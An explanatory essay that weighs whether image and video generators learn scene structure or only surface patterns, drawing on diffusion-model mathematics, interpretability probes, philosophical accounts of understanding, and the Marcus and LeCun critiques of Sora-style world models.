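# Do the features learned by image and video generators differ in kind from human perceptual understanding?

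## What image generators learn and what a difference in kind would be

Image and video generators are generative models, which are programs that learn from a large collection of examples to produce new items like them. They usually make pictures or clips from a written description. Engineers supply the examples and a training procedure but no rules about perspective or shadow, yet the pictures mostly have both. Researchers disagree about what the programs have learned. Some think they have learned which small patterns of colour and texture tend to sit next to each other, while others think they have learned something about the scenes in the pictures, such as how far away things are. Another dispute is whether anything in such a program differs in kind from what a person understands when looking at a scene.

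A "difference in kind" here means a difference that more data or a larger model of the same sort would not remove. For example, a generator that draws hands with six fingers differs from a competent artist in degree if training on ten times as many photographs would fix the error, and in kind if no number of photographs would.

### How a diffusion model learns and generates

Much of the debate concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Training prepares a network for this by running the process the other way. The procedure takes an image from the collection, mixes noise into it and has the network predict the original. Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, write the mixture for each pixel as

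z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

where x is the clean value of the pixel, ε is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. Suppose brightness runs from −1 for black to 1 for white, and take a fairly bright pixel, x = 0.6, with a noise value of −0.5. At t = 0.8 the noisy pixel is 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38, which is dimmer but still on the bright side. At t = 0.2 it is 0.12 − 0.40 = −0.28, and most of what remains is noise. Other treatments, such as Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, use square-root weights in place of t and 1 − t, with the same effect.

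The network receives all the noisy pixels together with t and outputs a prediction. Training measures the squared error and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it, repeating this many times across the whole collection. Most current networks output the noise, or the difference between image and noise, and a line of algebra converts between these and the image. In the example at t = 0.8, a network that predicts −0.5 for the noise has in effect predicted (0.38 + 0.10) / 0.8 = 0.6 for the pixel.

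Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is why predictions look blurry when the noise is heavy. Suppose a collection contains only two pictures, a blank wall in sunlight with every pixel at 0.6 and the same wall in shade with every pixel at −0.6. At t = 0.2, a noisy pixel of −0.28 is about equally likely to have come from either picture (the odds are 47 to 53, sunlit to shaded), so the best prediction is −0.03, a mid-grey that neither picture contains. At t = 0.8, the odds are about 9,000 to 1 that a noisy pixel of 0.38 came from the sunlit wall, and the best prediction is 0.6.

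Under heavy noise, one pixel is poor evidence of whether the wall is bright or dark, but the wall has many pixels, and they are all bright or all dark together. Pooling a hundred of them at t = 0.2 typically raises the odds on the correct wall to around 90 to 1. So a network reduces its error by using the dependencies between pixels, and this is the only pressure on it to learn anything about scenes. Which dependencies it learns, and how far across the picture they reach, are open questions.

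Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts a clean image, the procedure moves the noisy pixels a fraction of the way towards that prediction, and the network predicts again from the result. Under Li and He's rule, a step from t = 0.2 to t = 0.3 covers an eighth of the distance, so the pixel at −0.28 moves to about −0.25. They use 50 steps by default, while Lai and colleagues give 1,000 as typical for an earlier design. Early steps set the picture's overall arrangement and later ones add fine detail. Because the prediction sharpens as the noise falls, the process ends at one particular wall rather than the grey average.

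### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a pattern in the numbers a network computes between its input and output that correlates with some property of either. Researchers use the word in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single units, directions in the space of activity and parts of circuits among the things they call features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require the pattern to be causally relevant to the property as well as predictive of it. The first, looser definition is safer to start from because causal relevance is part of what the parties dispute.

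A linear probe predicts a chosen variable from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. To test for depth, researchers record the activity for many images along with the depth at each point, fit the weights on some of the images and test the probe on the rest. If the predictions are accurate, depth is decodable from the network. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) fitted such probes to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model trained without explicit depth information.

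*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) stresses that a network may not use a variable that a probe can read. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal activity to see how the output changes. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg altered the activity until their probe's reading put the foreground object somewhere else, then let the generator finish the picture and checked where the object was.

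### Why "statistical" does not mark the divide

People in this debate tend to conflate two questions. The question of structure is whether a model captures the variables that produce an image, such as depth, viewpoint, light and motion, and the relations among them, or only short-range correlations, the statistical dependences between nearby pixels or patches. The question of resemblance is whether what the model captures is like human seeing. The two questions can have different answers. A laser scanner records the depth of a room more exactly than any eye, but few people would say that it sees the room. Conversely, people may rely on simple local cues for part of what they see, and a model with only local cues would resemble them in that respect.

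Depth and viewpoint appear in images as statistical dependences among pixels, so the skeptics' common objection that a generator has learned "mere statistics" does not settle whether it has learned structure. Floor tiles shrink towards the horizon, parallel edges converge on a point that may lie outside the frame, and a shadow on one side of a picture is consistent with a lamp on the other. If the camera moves, all of these shift together. These dependences are the same kind of thing as the resemblance between two neighbouring pixels of blue sky, but they span most of the image.

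*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi et al., 2025) tested this with an artificial language whose hidden structure was known exactly. In this language, one hidden symbol expands into a short string of hidden symbols, each of which expands again, down to a row of visible symbols. Every hidden symbol has m interchangeable expansions, called synonyms. The diffusion models were trained only on the visible symbols. The paper then checked 1,024 strings generated by each trained model against the rules at every level.

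The models learned the rules that bind neighbours first and the higher rules later. The number of examples needed to learn the rules at level ℓ grew as m to the power ℓ + 1, where m is the number of synonyms per symbol. With four synonyms, each further level requires about four times as much data. The data needed by a simple clustering algorithm using only correlations grew at the same rate. The networks' internal activity also became less and less sensitive to which synonym had appeared, as it should if the network is tracking the hidden symbol behind it. So the models learned the hidden structure through correlations, which were the only way they could learn it.

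The result was similar for photographs, though the evidence is looser. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. It first produced textures, then object-like parts that did not form a scene, and finally coherent scenes. To measure this, they ran generated and real images through a separate recognition network and compared them layer by layer. The shallow layers, which respond to local detail, matched first and the deep ones last. This is good evidence that the reach of the learned dependences grows with training, but much weaker evidence about hidden variables, since nobody has the list of rules behind photographs. The deep layers could also match without the generator encoding depth or light as such.

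A generator that fails to keep a scene coherent because it was trained on too few examples differs only in degree from one that succeeds. The difference is one of kind if the network's design limits it to a small window around each pixel, a property called locality, because no amount of data will then let it match a shadow to a lamp on the far side of the room.

A model can capture long-range dependences without representing the structure that produces them. A program that stored every training photograph whole would reproduce all the long-range dependences in them, but nothing in it would represent viewpoint. It would store each image separately, even though a few variables account for an enormous number of possible images. Li and He build on this when they assume that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all pixel patterns. In a toy experiment, they embedded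 data with only two degrees of freedom in a space of up to 512 dimensions. A small network still worked at 512 dimensions when it predicted the clean data, but failed badly when it predicted noise. A network can therefore benefit when its data vary in only a few ways. It would take experiments to determine whether the few ways it finds in photographs correspond to depth and light or to something people have no word for. Barez and colleagues explicitly allow that a network's concepts may have no natural human description.

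### What a person grasps in a scene

Human perceptual understanding involves much more than naming things, and it begins with objects. According to *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021), people divide a scene into objects, which they then attend to, track and predict as the objects move. The main criterion for an object is physical cohesion. If someone pulled on a mug's handle, the rest of the mug would move with it, and no single view of the mug shows that this would happen.

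*Electroencephalographic Responses to the Number of Objects* describes scene perception as depending on the objects in a scene and their relative positions, with viewers using stored expectations about similar scenes to fill out the input. Observers can describe a street with cars and buildings from a picture so blurred that no single object is recognisable.

People also perceive parts of objects that are hidden from the eye. A cat behind a fence looks like one cat, not a row of slices. Psychologists call this amodal completion, and it happens almost constantly, since most objects in view have something in front of them and all of them have a back. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reports evidence that the visual system extends visible edges smoothly behind the obstacle and tends to complete shapes symmetrically, even when the result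 contradicts what the viewer knows about the object. Neurons in the first visual area of the monkey cortex respond to the hidden portion, slightly later than they would to a visible one. So this part of human vision draws on knowledge of the world that is absent from the image, and some of that knowledge seems to work like a rule of thumb that the visual system applies automatically.

Finally, people expect events to unfold in certain ways. A viewer who sees a glass tipping over the edge of a table expects it to fall, and one who sees a ball roll behind a sofa expects it to come out the other side. This is the most demanding part of the comparison for video generators, because a clip has to show what happens next.

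### What understanding might consist in

Two people could agree on every fact about a generator and still disagree on whether it understands scenes. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, trace such disagreements to different views of what understanding is. They distinguish two core accounts, one based on internal models and the other on ability. They also describe two requirements that can be added to either account, one about causal history and the other about experience.

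On a model-based account, understanding depends on a system's internal properties. The usual candidate is a world model, an internal representation of an environment's state and how that state changes. For an image generator, the relevant evidence would come from probes and interventions. It is difficult to say which internal properties count, but containing the right information is not enough. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it, and suggest that one would hesitate to say that person understands the law.

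On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. The review connects this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that to understand a word is to be able to use it, and with the philosopher James Woodward's emphasis on answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Test scores fit this account well, but inferring an ability from a score always requires an argument, because a test covers finitely many cases and an ability is general. For example, a system trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

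The requirement of causal history is that the model or ability must have come about through the right sort of contact with its subject. For example, a system's category number 949 concerns strawberries because the training images under that number were of strawberries. A generator trained on photographs has this sort of link to real scenes, because light from those scenes produced the photographs. Training on synthetic images weakens the link, though it may also improve performance.

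The experience requirement holds that understanding some things takes having felt or perceived them. The review quotes the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, meaning that the girl has not felt it. Applied to vision, the requirement would imply that a system with no visual experience lacks part of what people understand about a scene. Researchers have no accepted way to measure such experience in a machine. The review leans towards treating experience as one of the causes of understanding, not as understanding itself.

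### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the matching distance from a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION scores lower because it ignores air resistance, which affected the observations in the table.

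Two fictional scientists accept these figures but draw opposite conclusions. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score only as indirect evidence of understanding and ranks EQUATION higher, because the formula captures something about the process that produced the data.

A model-based account supports Dr Decode, because EQUATION contains an explicit relation between time and distance and LOOK-UP does not. Whether an ability-based account supports Dr Benchmark depends on the test. If the table lists only whole seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds and LOOK-UP gives no answer. An ability-based account that counts performance on new cases therefore favours EQUATION too.

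Causal history complicates the ranking. If LOOK-UP's entries are measurements of real falling objects, including the effects of air resistance, the program has a direct causal link to those objects. That link would support only a narrow claim about those objects and no claim about gravity. The example leaves EQUATION's history unspecified. Experience, as a criterion, gives no clear answer for either program. The nearest parallel in the review is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them.

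The two programs also show what a difference in kind would be. Adding rows brings LOOK-UP closer to EQUATION within the range of its table, so the gap there is one of degree. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, both programs give wrong answers. Changing one number corrects EQUATION for every time. Every row of LOOK-UP is wrong, and more rows measured on Earth would not have helped, because the table doesn't record gravity anywhere. Gravity is editable in EQUATION, meaning that someone can set it inside the program and the output changes as it would if real gravity changed.

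Ranking image generators by picture quality is like ranking these programs by their 83% and 76%. A generator that stored and recombined a huge stock of patches might well produce more realistic pictures than one with correct but simplified geometry, and so would rank first. A trained network could also combine the two approaches, treating depth much as EQUATION treats gravity while drawing hands from something closer to a table.

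## The view that generators recombine surface patterns

A network could draw convincing pictures with very little of what EQUATION has and an enormous amount of what LOOK-UP has. Several researchers think image and video generators work this way. In their view, a generator learns a vast number of visual patterns and ways to join them, but nothing that represents the objects in the pictures. Training on more images would add more patterns but still no representations of objects, so a generator would differ in kind from a person looking at a scene.

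### Marcus's three questions

In his September 2022 essay *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguished three questions about that year's image generators: whether the pictures were good, whether they matched the user's written prompt, and whether the system understood the world the pictures showed. He thought that only highly trained artists could draw better, but that the pictures matched the prompts inconsistently. He argued that only the question of understanding determined whether the generators were a step towards general intelligence.

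Marcus wanted a test with right answers. The designer Irina Blok had got a generator to draw a cup full of holes that still held its coffee, but there is no correct picture of an impossible object to compare the result with. So Marcus asked for ordinary objects with their parts described by what they do, such as a bicycle with labels on the parts that roll on the ground, or a person with the parts that hold things colored purple. Nine further attempts at the purple hands with Stable Diffusion produced one marginal success.

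Marcus made the same case against video generators when OpenAI presented Sora in 2024. *No, Sora has not “learned physics”* argues that the laws of physics are about objects, whereas Sora models only pixels and images. On this view, when a physically correct continuation conflicts with a smooth-looking one, Sora produces the smooth-looking one.

Marcus's recent examples come from much better systems. In June 2025 he tried Google's Imagen 4 and reported in *Image generation* that it failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. It also failed to draw a watch showing 3:20. Most advertisements show watches at 10:10, and generators tend to draw that time whatever the prompt.

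In April 2026 a new image engine for ChatGPT produced a labelled bicycle that looked right at a glance. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus checked the labels and found "rear brake" attached to the large gear at the back. Many modern bicycles have a disc brake there, but the bicycle in the drawing had an older type of brake, which sits elsewhere. The engine had apparently combined the brake position from one design with the drawing of another, which is a clear example of what the critics mean by recombination.

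### Producing a video and controlling a system

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similar verdict from a different starting point. He asks whether a system that produces videos could use what it has learned to act. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he defines a world model by how it handles actions. Given the present state and an action, it returns the next state:

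state at t + 1 = F(state at t, action)

With such an F, a machine can plan. It runs several possible sequences of actions through F, scores each predicted outcome against a goal and carries out the sequence with the best score.

Suppose a cup stands ten centimetres from the edge of a table, and a robot has to move it without dropping it. F should predict that the cup will be safe after a push of five centimetres and broken after a push of fifteen. Suppose also that most online clips of cups near table edges exist because the cup fell. A video generator that continues a picture of the cup will then usually show it falling. That prediction is accurate for online clips, but it doesn't help the robot choose a push.

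*From language models to world models*, published by the French data protection regulator CNIL, argues that generators like Sora are not world models because their videos are fixed and nobody can use them to compare alternative actions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise does not count a model that merely generates plausible futures as a world model.

This objection is sound for a generator that takes only a prompt and some opening frames. More clips of the same sort would not remove the problem, but engineers can remove it by recording actions along with the video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, classifies several systems as world models even though they generate future frames. These systems work from a planned sequence of controls. Vista, for example, takes a car's intended path, and IRASim takes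 a robot's movements. So a model can generate frames and also predict the effects of actions.

LeCun also objects to predicting images at all. In *World Models*, a June 2026 talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) imagined a camera turning slowly across the lecture hall and stopping halfway. A system could predict that there would be more seats and eventually a wall, but not the faces or which chairs were empty, because the first half of the clip doesn't contain that information. In such cases, his early networks predicted a blurry average of the possible futures, much like the mid-grey wall in the two-picture example. Diffusion models avoid the blur, but LeCun thinks their task is easier than it seems, since they need to produce only one "cute-looking" video, not represent everything that might happen. He thinks the evidence shows that they do not understand the world.

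LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has one network summarise the coming frames and another predict the summary. The summary can leave out whatever is unpredictable. He compares this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives a gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and quantity without using the positions of its molecules.

The remark about one video is true of how people use a generator but less true of how it learns. Each run produces a single clip, and different starting noise produces another. In training, the best prediction averages over the possible videos, so a network that ignored the alternatives would have a larger error. LeCun also acknowledges that most video generators make their predictions in a compressed space and then turn the result into pixels. These generators also discard some detail, although they have to keep enough to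 reconstruct the picture. The remaining part of his objection is that generators use much of their capacity on detail that is useless for planning. That may be true, but it would not by itself make them different in kind from human perception.

In the same talk, LeCun says that machines can already learn from passive video that the world is three-dimensional, so he does not think that watching without acting is the obstacle either.

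In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Marcus agrees with LeCun about generators but also criticizes LeCun's JEPA. He says that a world model needs explicit, structured knowledge of objects, space, time and causes, in a form that a program can look up and reason with, and he regards JEPA as one more opaque neural network. By this standard, the difference in kind is between systems that have such knowledge and those that don't, whereas LeCun places it between JEPA and the generators.

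### What lies outside the frame

Someone who leaves a pan heating on the stove and walks out of the kitchen still believes the pan is there, and expects it to be hotter ten minutes later. LeCun makes the general point that perception covers only what is currently in view, so a system needs memory to have a complete idea of the state of the world.

A generator need not represent a whole space at once. Google's Project Genie, released in January 2026, generates a world that a user can explore. According to Mint, when Genie generates a supermarket aisle, the neighbouring aisles do not exist for the model until the user walks into them. A session lasts at most 60 seconds, after which the simulation starts to degrade. Marble, a model from World Labs, instead creates the entire space at the outset.

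*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes video frames as a partial and indirect view of the world. Training scores a generator on those frames, so anything out of view affects the score only if it affects a later frame. For example, if a clip leaves a pan heating on a stove and returns once it is hot, a generator that draws the pan cold gets a worse score. Copying the pan from an earlier frame would not prevent this, because no earlier frame shows it hot. Training therefore pushes generators to keep track of unseen things, but how strongly depends on how many clips leave something and come back to it.

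Training on still images doesn't push a generator to represent what lies outside the frame, because a photograph never goes on to show it. But a person looking at a photograph doesn't know what was outside the frame either, and merely assumes, for example, that a street continues.

Developers treat the lack of persistence as a fault that they can repair. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview on an investor's podcast, Sora's makers say that the small blocks of video their network processes help enable object permanence, the continued existence of things that have passed out of sight. They have a product to promote, however. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) cites two papers from that year on the same fault, one on simulating events out of sight and one on adding memory. If adding memory solves the problem, then generators without it differ in kind from human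 perception, but this tells us little about generators in general.

### How people put an image together

In *Image Engines*, a short companion to his 2024 paper *Pictorial Syntax*, the philosopher Kevin Lande suggests that people understand images through something like a grammar. On his account, they divide an image into elements and combine these according to rules, which lets them make sense of pictures they have never seen before.

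One of Lande's examples is a photograph by Bela Borsodi, composed to look like four separate pictures side by side. Viewers struggle to see it as a single scene even after learning that it is one. Lande suggests that they follow a rule under which two neighbouring patches belong to one natural image only if smooth curves could join lines in one to lines in the other.

Another example is a Hokusai print in which trees stand in front of Mount Fuji. A flat painted façade with no mountain behind the trees could have produced the same image, but people see the mountain continue behind them. According to Lande, this is because the viewer's grammar groups the outline of the mountain as one unit and the outline of a tree as another.

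Lande presents all this as a hypothesis worth taking seriously, and he allows that viewers of the Borsodi photograph may just have rigid expectations. He isn't arguing about generators, and his account would imply a difference in kind only if they lacked such a grammar. The evidence that they lack one is poor. The diffusion models that Favero and colleagues trained on an artificial language learned its hidden rules level by level. The rule of connecting lines also concerns only what happens where two patches meet, so a generator that had learned only short-range correlations might obey it.

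In the Hokusai print, both arrangements produce the same pixels, so a generator's picture of trees in front of a mountain cannot show whether anything inside the network groups the outlines as a person does.

### From errors to a difference in kind

The critics' arguments fit together roughly as follows.

1. People looking at a scene represent its objects, how the parts fit together, what the parts do, and some of what is out of view.
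2. Training scores a generator only on how closely it predicts images.
3. A network can score well by combining surface patterns, without representing the things in premise 1.
4. Generators make errors that a system representing those things would not make.
5. So generators represent only surface patterns.
6. More data or a larger model of the same sort would not change this.
7. So what generators represent differs in kind from what people represent.

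Premise 2 is a fair description of basic training, and LOOK-UP illustrates premise 3. The trouble starts with the errors.

People make many of the same errors. After the labelled bicycle, Marcus asked ChatGPT for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the image showed a rear gear mechanism inside the back wheel. He concedes that the average human couldn't complete the task either. Most people who fail at it still understand scenes, so premise 4 is false as it stands. A critic can still argue that the errors differ in type. Someone who has forgotten how a gear mechanism works will probably draw it vaguely, while the generator draws it in crisp detail in an impossible place. That difference is real, but it may only reflect how much better generators draw than most people.

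The step from 4 to 5 is also weak, because a network can represent more than its pictures show. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Marcus himself reported that people could get Google's Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by rewording the prompt. He concluded that the fault lay in connecting language to images, not in generating images. This supports his criticism of Google's claims about language, but it weakens the case that the image-generating part lacks the structure.

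Tests that rely on labels have the same problem. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* discusses a possum drawing that one tester found reasonable, though its labels were bad.

In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) reports asking ChatGPT-4o for a coffee cup with many holes. After he objected twice that the picture was physically impossible, the program replied that such a cup would leak immediately and offered to add a solid inner lining. It then drew much the same cup with no lining visible. The relevant fact was available to the part of the system that writes but had no effect on the drawing. The error therefore counts against the part that draws, which is the part in dispute.

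In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus points out that many different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so we can seldom learn much about a system's mechanism from a single output. He was warning against reading too much into successes, but his reasoning applies equally to failures.

One objection to premise 6 is that generators keep making fewer errors. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 a generator would get at least three of five awkward prompts right, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. A prompt counted if one picture in ten was right in every detail. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the best systems got none right in June 2022, one that September, two in January 2024, three by his own count in December 2024, and all five in June 2025. Davis found a similar trend on 17 older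 prompts, with 11 failures in November 2024 and four in July 2025.

Alexander concludes that understanding is just matching deeper patterns, and that people's remaining advantage is a large difference "in degree rather than in kind". But his figures don't isolate the effect of size or data, because they come from different systems built by OpenAI and Google. Some of the improvement may come from design changes, which the definition of a difference in kind leaves out.

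Marcus objects that companies can train on any prompt that has circulated publicly. He says he needed only minutes to find new failures. One prompt asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and ChatGPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. Alexander also found a hard prompt that the same system got wrong. He compares the failure to that of a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, though he admits that the program has access to the prompt the whole time.

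Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Even if he is right, failures on long prompts full of odd details cannot settle premise 6. These prompts are harder as well as less familiar, so a steadily improving system would also master them last. A better test is to compare "astronaut rides horse" with "horse rides astronaut", which use the same words but differ in how familiar the scene is. Premise 6 would have direct support if successive versions of one generator, each trained on more images, improved on many familiar prompts of this sort but never on their reversals. Testers would also have to reword the reversed prompts to check that the language was not causing the failures.

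## The view that predicting images well recovers the scene behind them

Supporters of this view agree that training rewards only prediction, but they think a network cannot become very good at predicting images without estimating what scene each one shows. Critics hold that a network can predict images well by joining surface patterns together. If the supporters are right, a generator that predicts better also comes closer to what a person grasps in a scene, and the remaining difference is one of degree.

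### Why better guesses depend on the scene

The best guess under squared error is an average of possible clean images, each of which shows some scene. One can therefore take the average in two stages, first within each possible scene and then across scenes:

best guess = sum over scenes s of P(s | noisy image) × (average clean image for s, given the noisy image)

Here P(s | noisy image) is the probability that s is the scene, given the noisy image. A network whose predictions reflect the wrong probabilities makes a larger error than it needs to.

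Suppose a photograph shows a ball on a table, with a lamp at either the left or the right edge. The patch of table just to the right of the ball is in shadow if the lamp is on the left, with a pixel value of −0.6, and bright if the lamp is on the right, with a value of 0.6. Heavy noise has ruined the patch and the area around it. A network that uses only this area has to treat the two cases as equally likely, so it predicts 0, and its squared error is 0.36 either way. If the pixels at the far edges, taken together, make it 95% likely that the lamp is on the left, the best guess becomes 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.05 × 0.6 = −0.54, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.07.

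The lamp's position also helps predict the highlight on the ball, the shading on the wall and the shadows of everything else on the table. Without it, a network would need separate rules linking all these patches, and its capacity is limited. Proponents therefore expect training to favour networks that compute a few variables such as the lamp's position. They expect more images and larger networks to improve the estimates.

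The two-stage average is a mathematical identity that determines the best guess but not how a network arrives at it, so this expectation about networks does not follow from the formula alone. For a finite collection of training images, a perfect predictor would reproduce the stored images. The argument therefore needs the further claim that, for a network of limited size, estimating scenes takes less capacity than storing patterns.

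Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about networks that predict text. They say that a network can compress data efficiently only if its internal variables correlate with variables in the process that produced the data. They add that this correlation alone does not make an internal variable a representation of the external one.

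### The world-simulator claim

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (February 2024) makes a strong version of this claim about its video generator, Sora. Sora is a diffusion model that works on compressed video, cut into patches that each cover a small area for a short time. It had no built-in rules about objects or three-dimensional space. Even so, people and scenery in its clips moved consistently as the camera turned, animals often remained in the scene after being hidden from view, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI attributed these abilities purely to scale and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to simulators of the physical world.

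The evidence consisted of sample clips, with no count of how often each ability failed. OpenAI itself reported that glass did not shatter properly and that food sometimes looked unchanged after someone ate it. It also withheld the details of the model, so outsiders could not check how much these abilities were due to scale.

Later tests were more systematic. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on a range of visual tasks using prompts alone, and concluded that it could learn and reason without task-specific training. A language model rewrote the prompts first and probably solved some of the tasks itself, although the researchers found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the key ones. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) found that Veo 3 handled simple spatial layouts but became inconsistent when the perspective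 changed in complex ways. On geometry tasks such as folding a flat pattern into a cube, it often produced misaligned or self-intersecting shapes.

OpenAI has since changed course. In March, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora's research team would keep working on world simulation for robotics. In November, Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reported that the company had moved its robotics researchers to other teams. According to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), a spokeswoman said researchers had begun the year thinking models like Sora were the best route to robots, because making realistic video requires understanding the physical world. She said they changed their minds when general models such as GPT-6 Astra proved directly useful for robotics. In a simulated test of handling objects, an agent built on Astra succeeded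 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the best specialised robotics model.

This counts against video generation as the best route to robots. It is much weaker evidence about whether video generators represent scenes, since a model could represent a scene well and still be a slow or inefficient way to control a robot arm.

### Turning an image generator into a vision system

Realistic pictures are only indirect evidence of what a generator has learned about scenes. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues sought more direct evidence by training an image generator to produce measurements. They continued training Google's Nano Banana Pro on its original data mixed with a small share of examples from standard computer-vision tasks, and called the result Vision Banana.

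Every answer is a picture. Asked to mark the skateboard in pure yellow, the system redraws the photograph with a yellow region, and a program collects the pixels close to that yellow. For distance, the researchers convert each depth d, in metres, to a number between 0 and 1. With their settings the formula simplifies to

f(d) = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

The formula assigns 0.17 to a wall 1 metre away and 0.75 to one 10 metres away. Each number corresponds to a colour on a fixed path from black to white, so a program can turn the colours back into metres. The formula gives nearby distances more of the colour range because they matter more for tasks such as grasping.

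Gabeur and colleagues compared Vision Banana, which had not trained on data from the tests, with specialist systems. The same was true of the specialists below, except that Lotus-2 had trained on one of the four datasets behind its score:

| Task | Vision Banana | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each pixel of a street scene to a category | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Outline the object that a phrase describes | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
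| Outline the object that a complex query implies | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Outline every instance of a named thing | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) |
| Estimate distance (share of points close to the true value) | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Estimate which way surfaces face (error in degrees, lower is better) | 18.9 | 19.6 (Lotus-2) |

The system could still generate images, winning 53.5% of human comparisons with the original Nano Banana Pro on generating images from text and 47.8% on editing them.

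Most of the margins are small, and systems trained on a test's own data sometimes did better than Vision Banana. SAM 3, for example, scored 54.1 on outlining every instance after training on that test's dataset. On the nuScenes driving scenes, Vision Banana scored only 0.643 for distance, against 0.840 for the specialist UniK3D.

It is hard to tell how much of the ability was there before the extra training. The depth examples all came from computer-rendered scenes, so the ability to judge distance in real photographs probably came largely from learning to generate images. But Gabeur and colleagues say only that they mixed in the new examples at a "very low ratio", which could still be a lot of pictures in an enormous collection. On two of the tasks, the model also had help from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which decided whether the named thing was in the picture, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which turned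 complex queries into plain descriptions. Giving the same extra training to a similar network that had never learned to generate images would show how much each stage contributed.

The study is still the best single piece of evidence that generators learn about scenes, because a network that had stored only local textures would have had little to build on when learning to estimate distance in metres. It does not show that the generator uses distance when it draws an ordinary kitchen. Testing that requires probes and interventions.

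### Do different networks converge on one picture of the world?

If predicting well leads a network towards representing the scene, networks with different designs and training data should develop similar internal activity. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, images and sentences are like those shadows, and networks trained on either are recovering the same world behind them.

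The similarity score for two networks given the same items is the average share of nearest neighbours they have in common. An item's nearest neighbours in a network are the other items that produce the most similar activity. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had activity more similar to one another than those that did badly. Language networks that predicted text better also grouped captions more like vision networks grouped the matching pictures.

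Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best arrangement, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling apart pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In such a network, the similarity between observations a and b comes to match, up to a constant,

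log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

which is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts and about 2.3 if they do so ten times as often. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these values are the same for pictures and sentences, so the two networks agree. Real sentences leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover such cases.

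In one example that bears directly on human perception, they worked out how often colours occur together in a set of small photographs and used this to arrange the colours by similarity. The arrangement roughly matched the one people perceive, and so did an arrangement derived from text.

The agreement between vision and language networks reached only 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated networks share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, where n is the number of items and k the length of each list. With their 1,024 items and ten neighbours, chance agreement is about 0.01, which gives a rough reference point for the 0.16.

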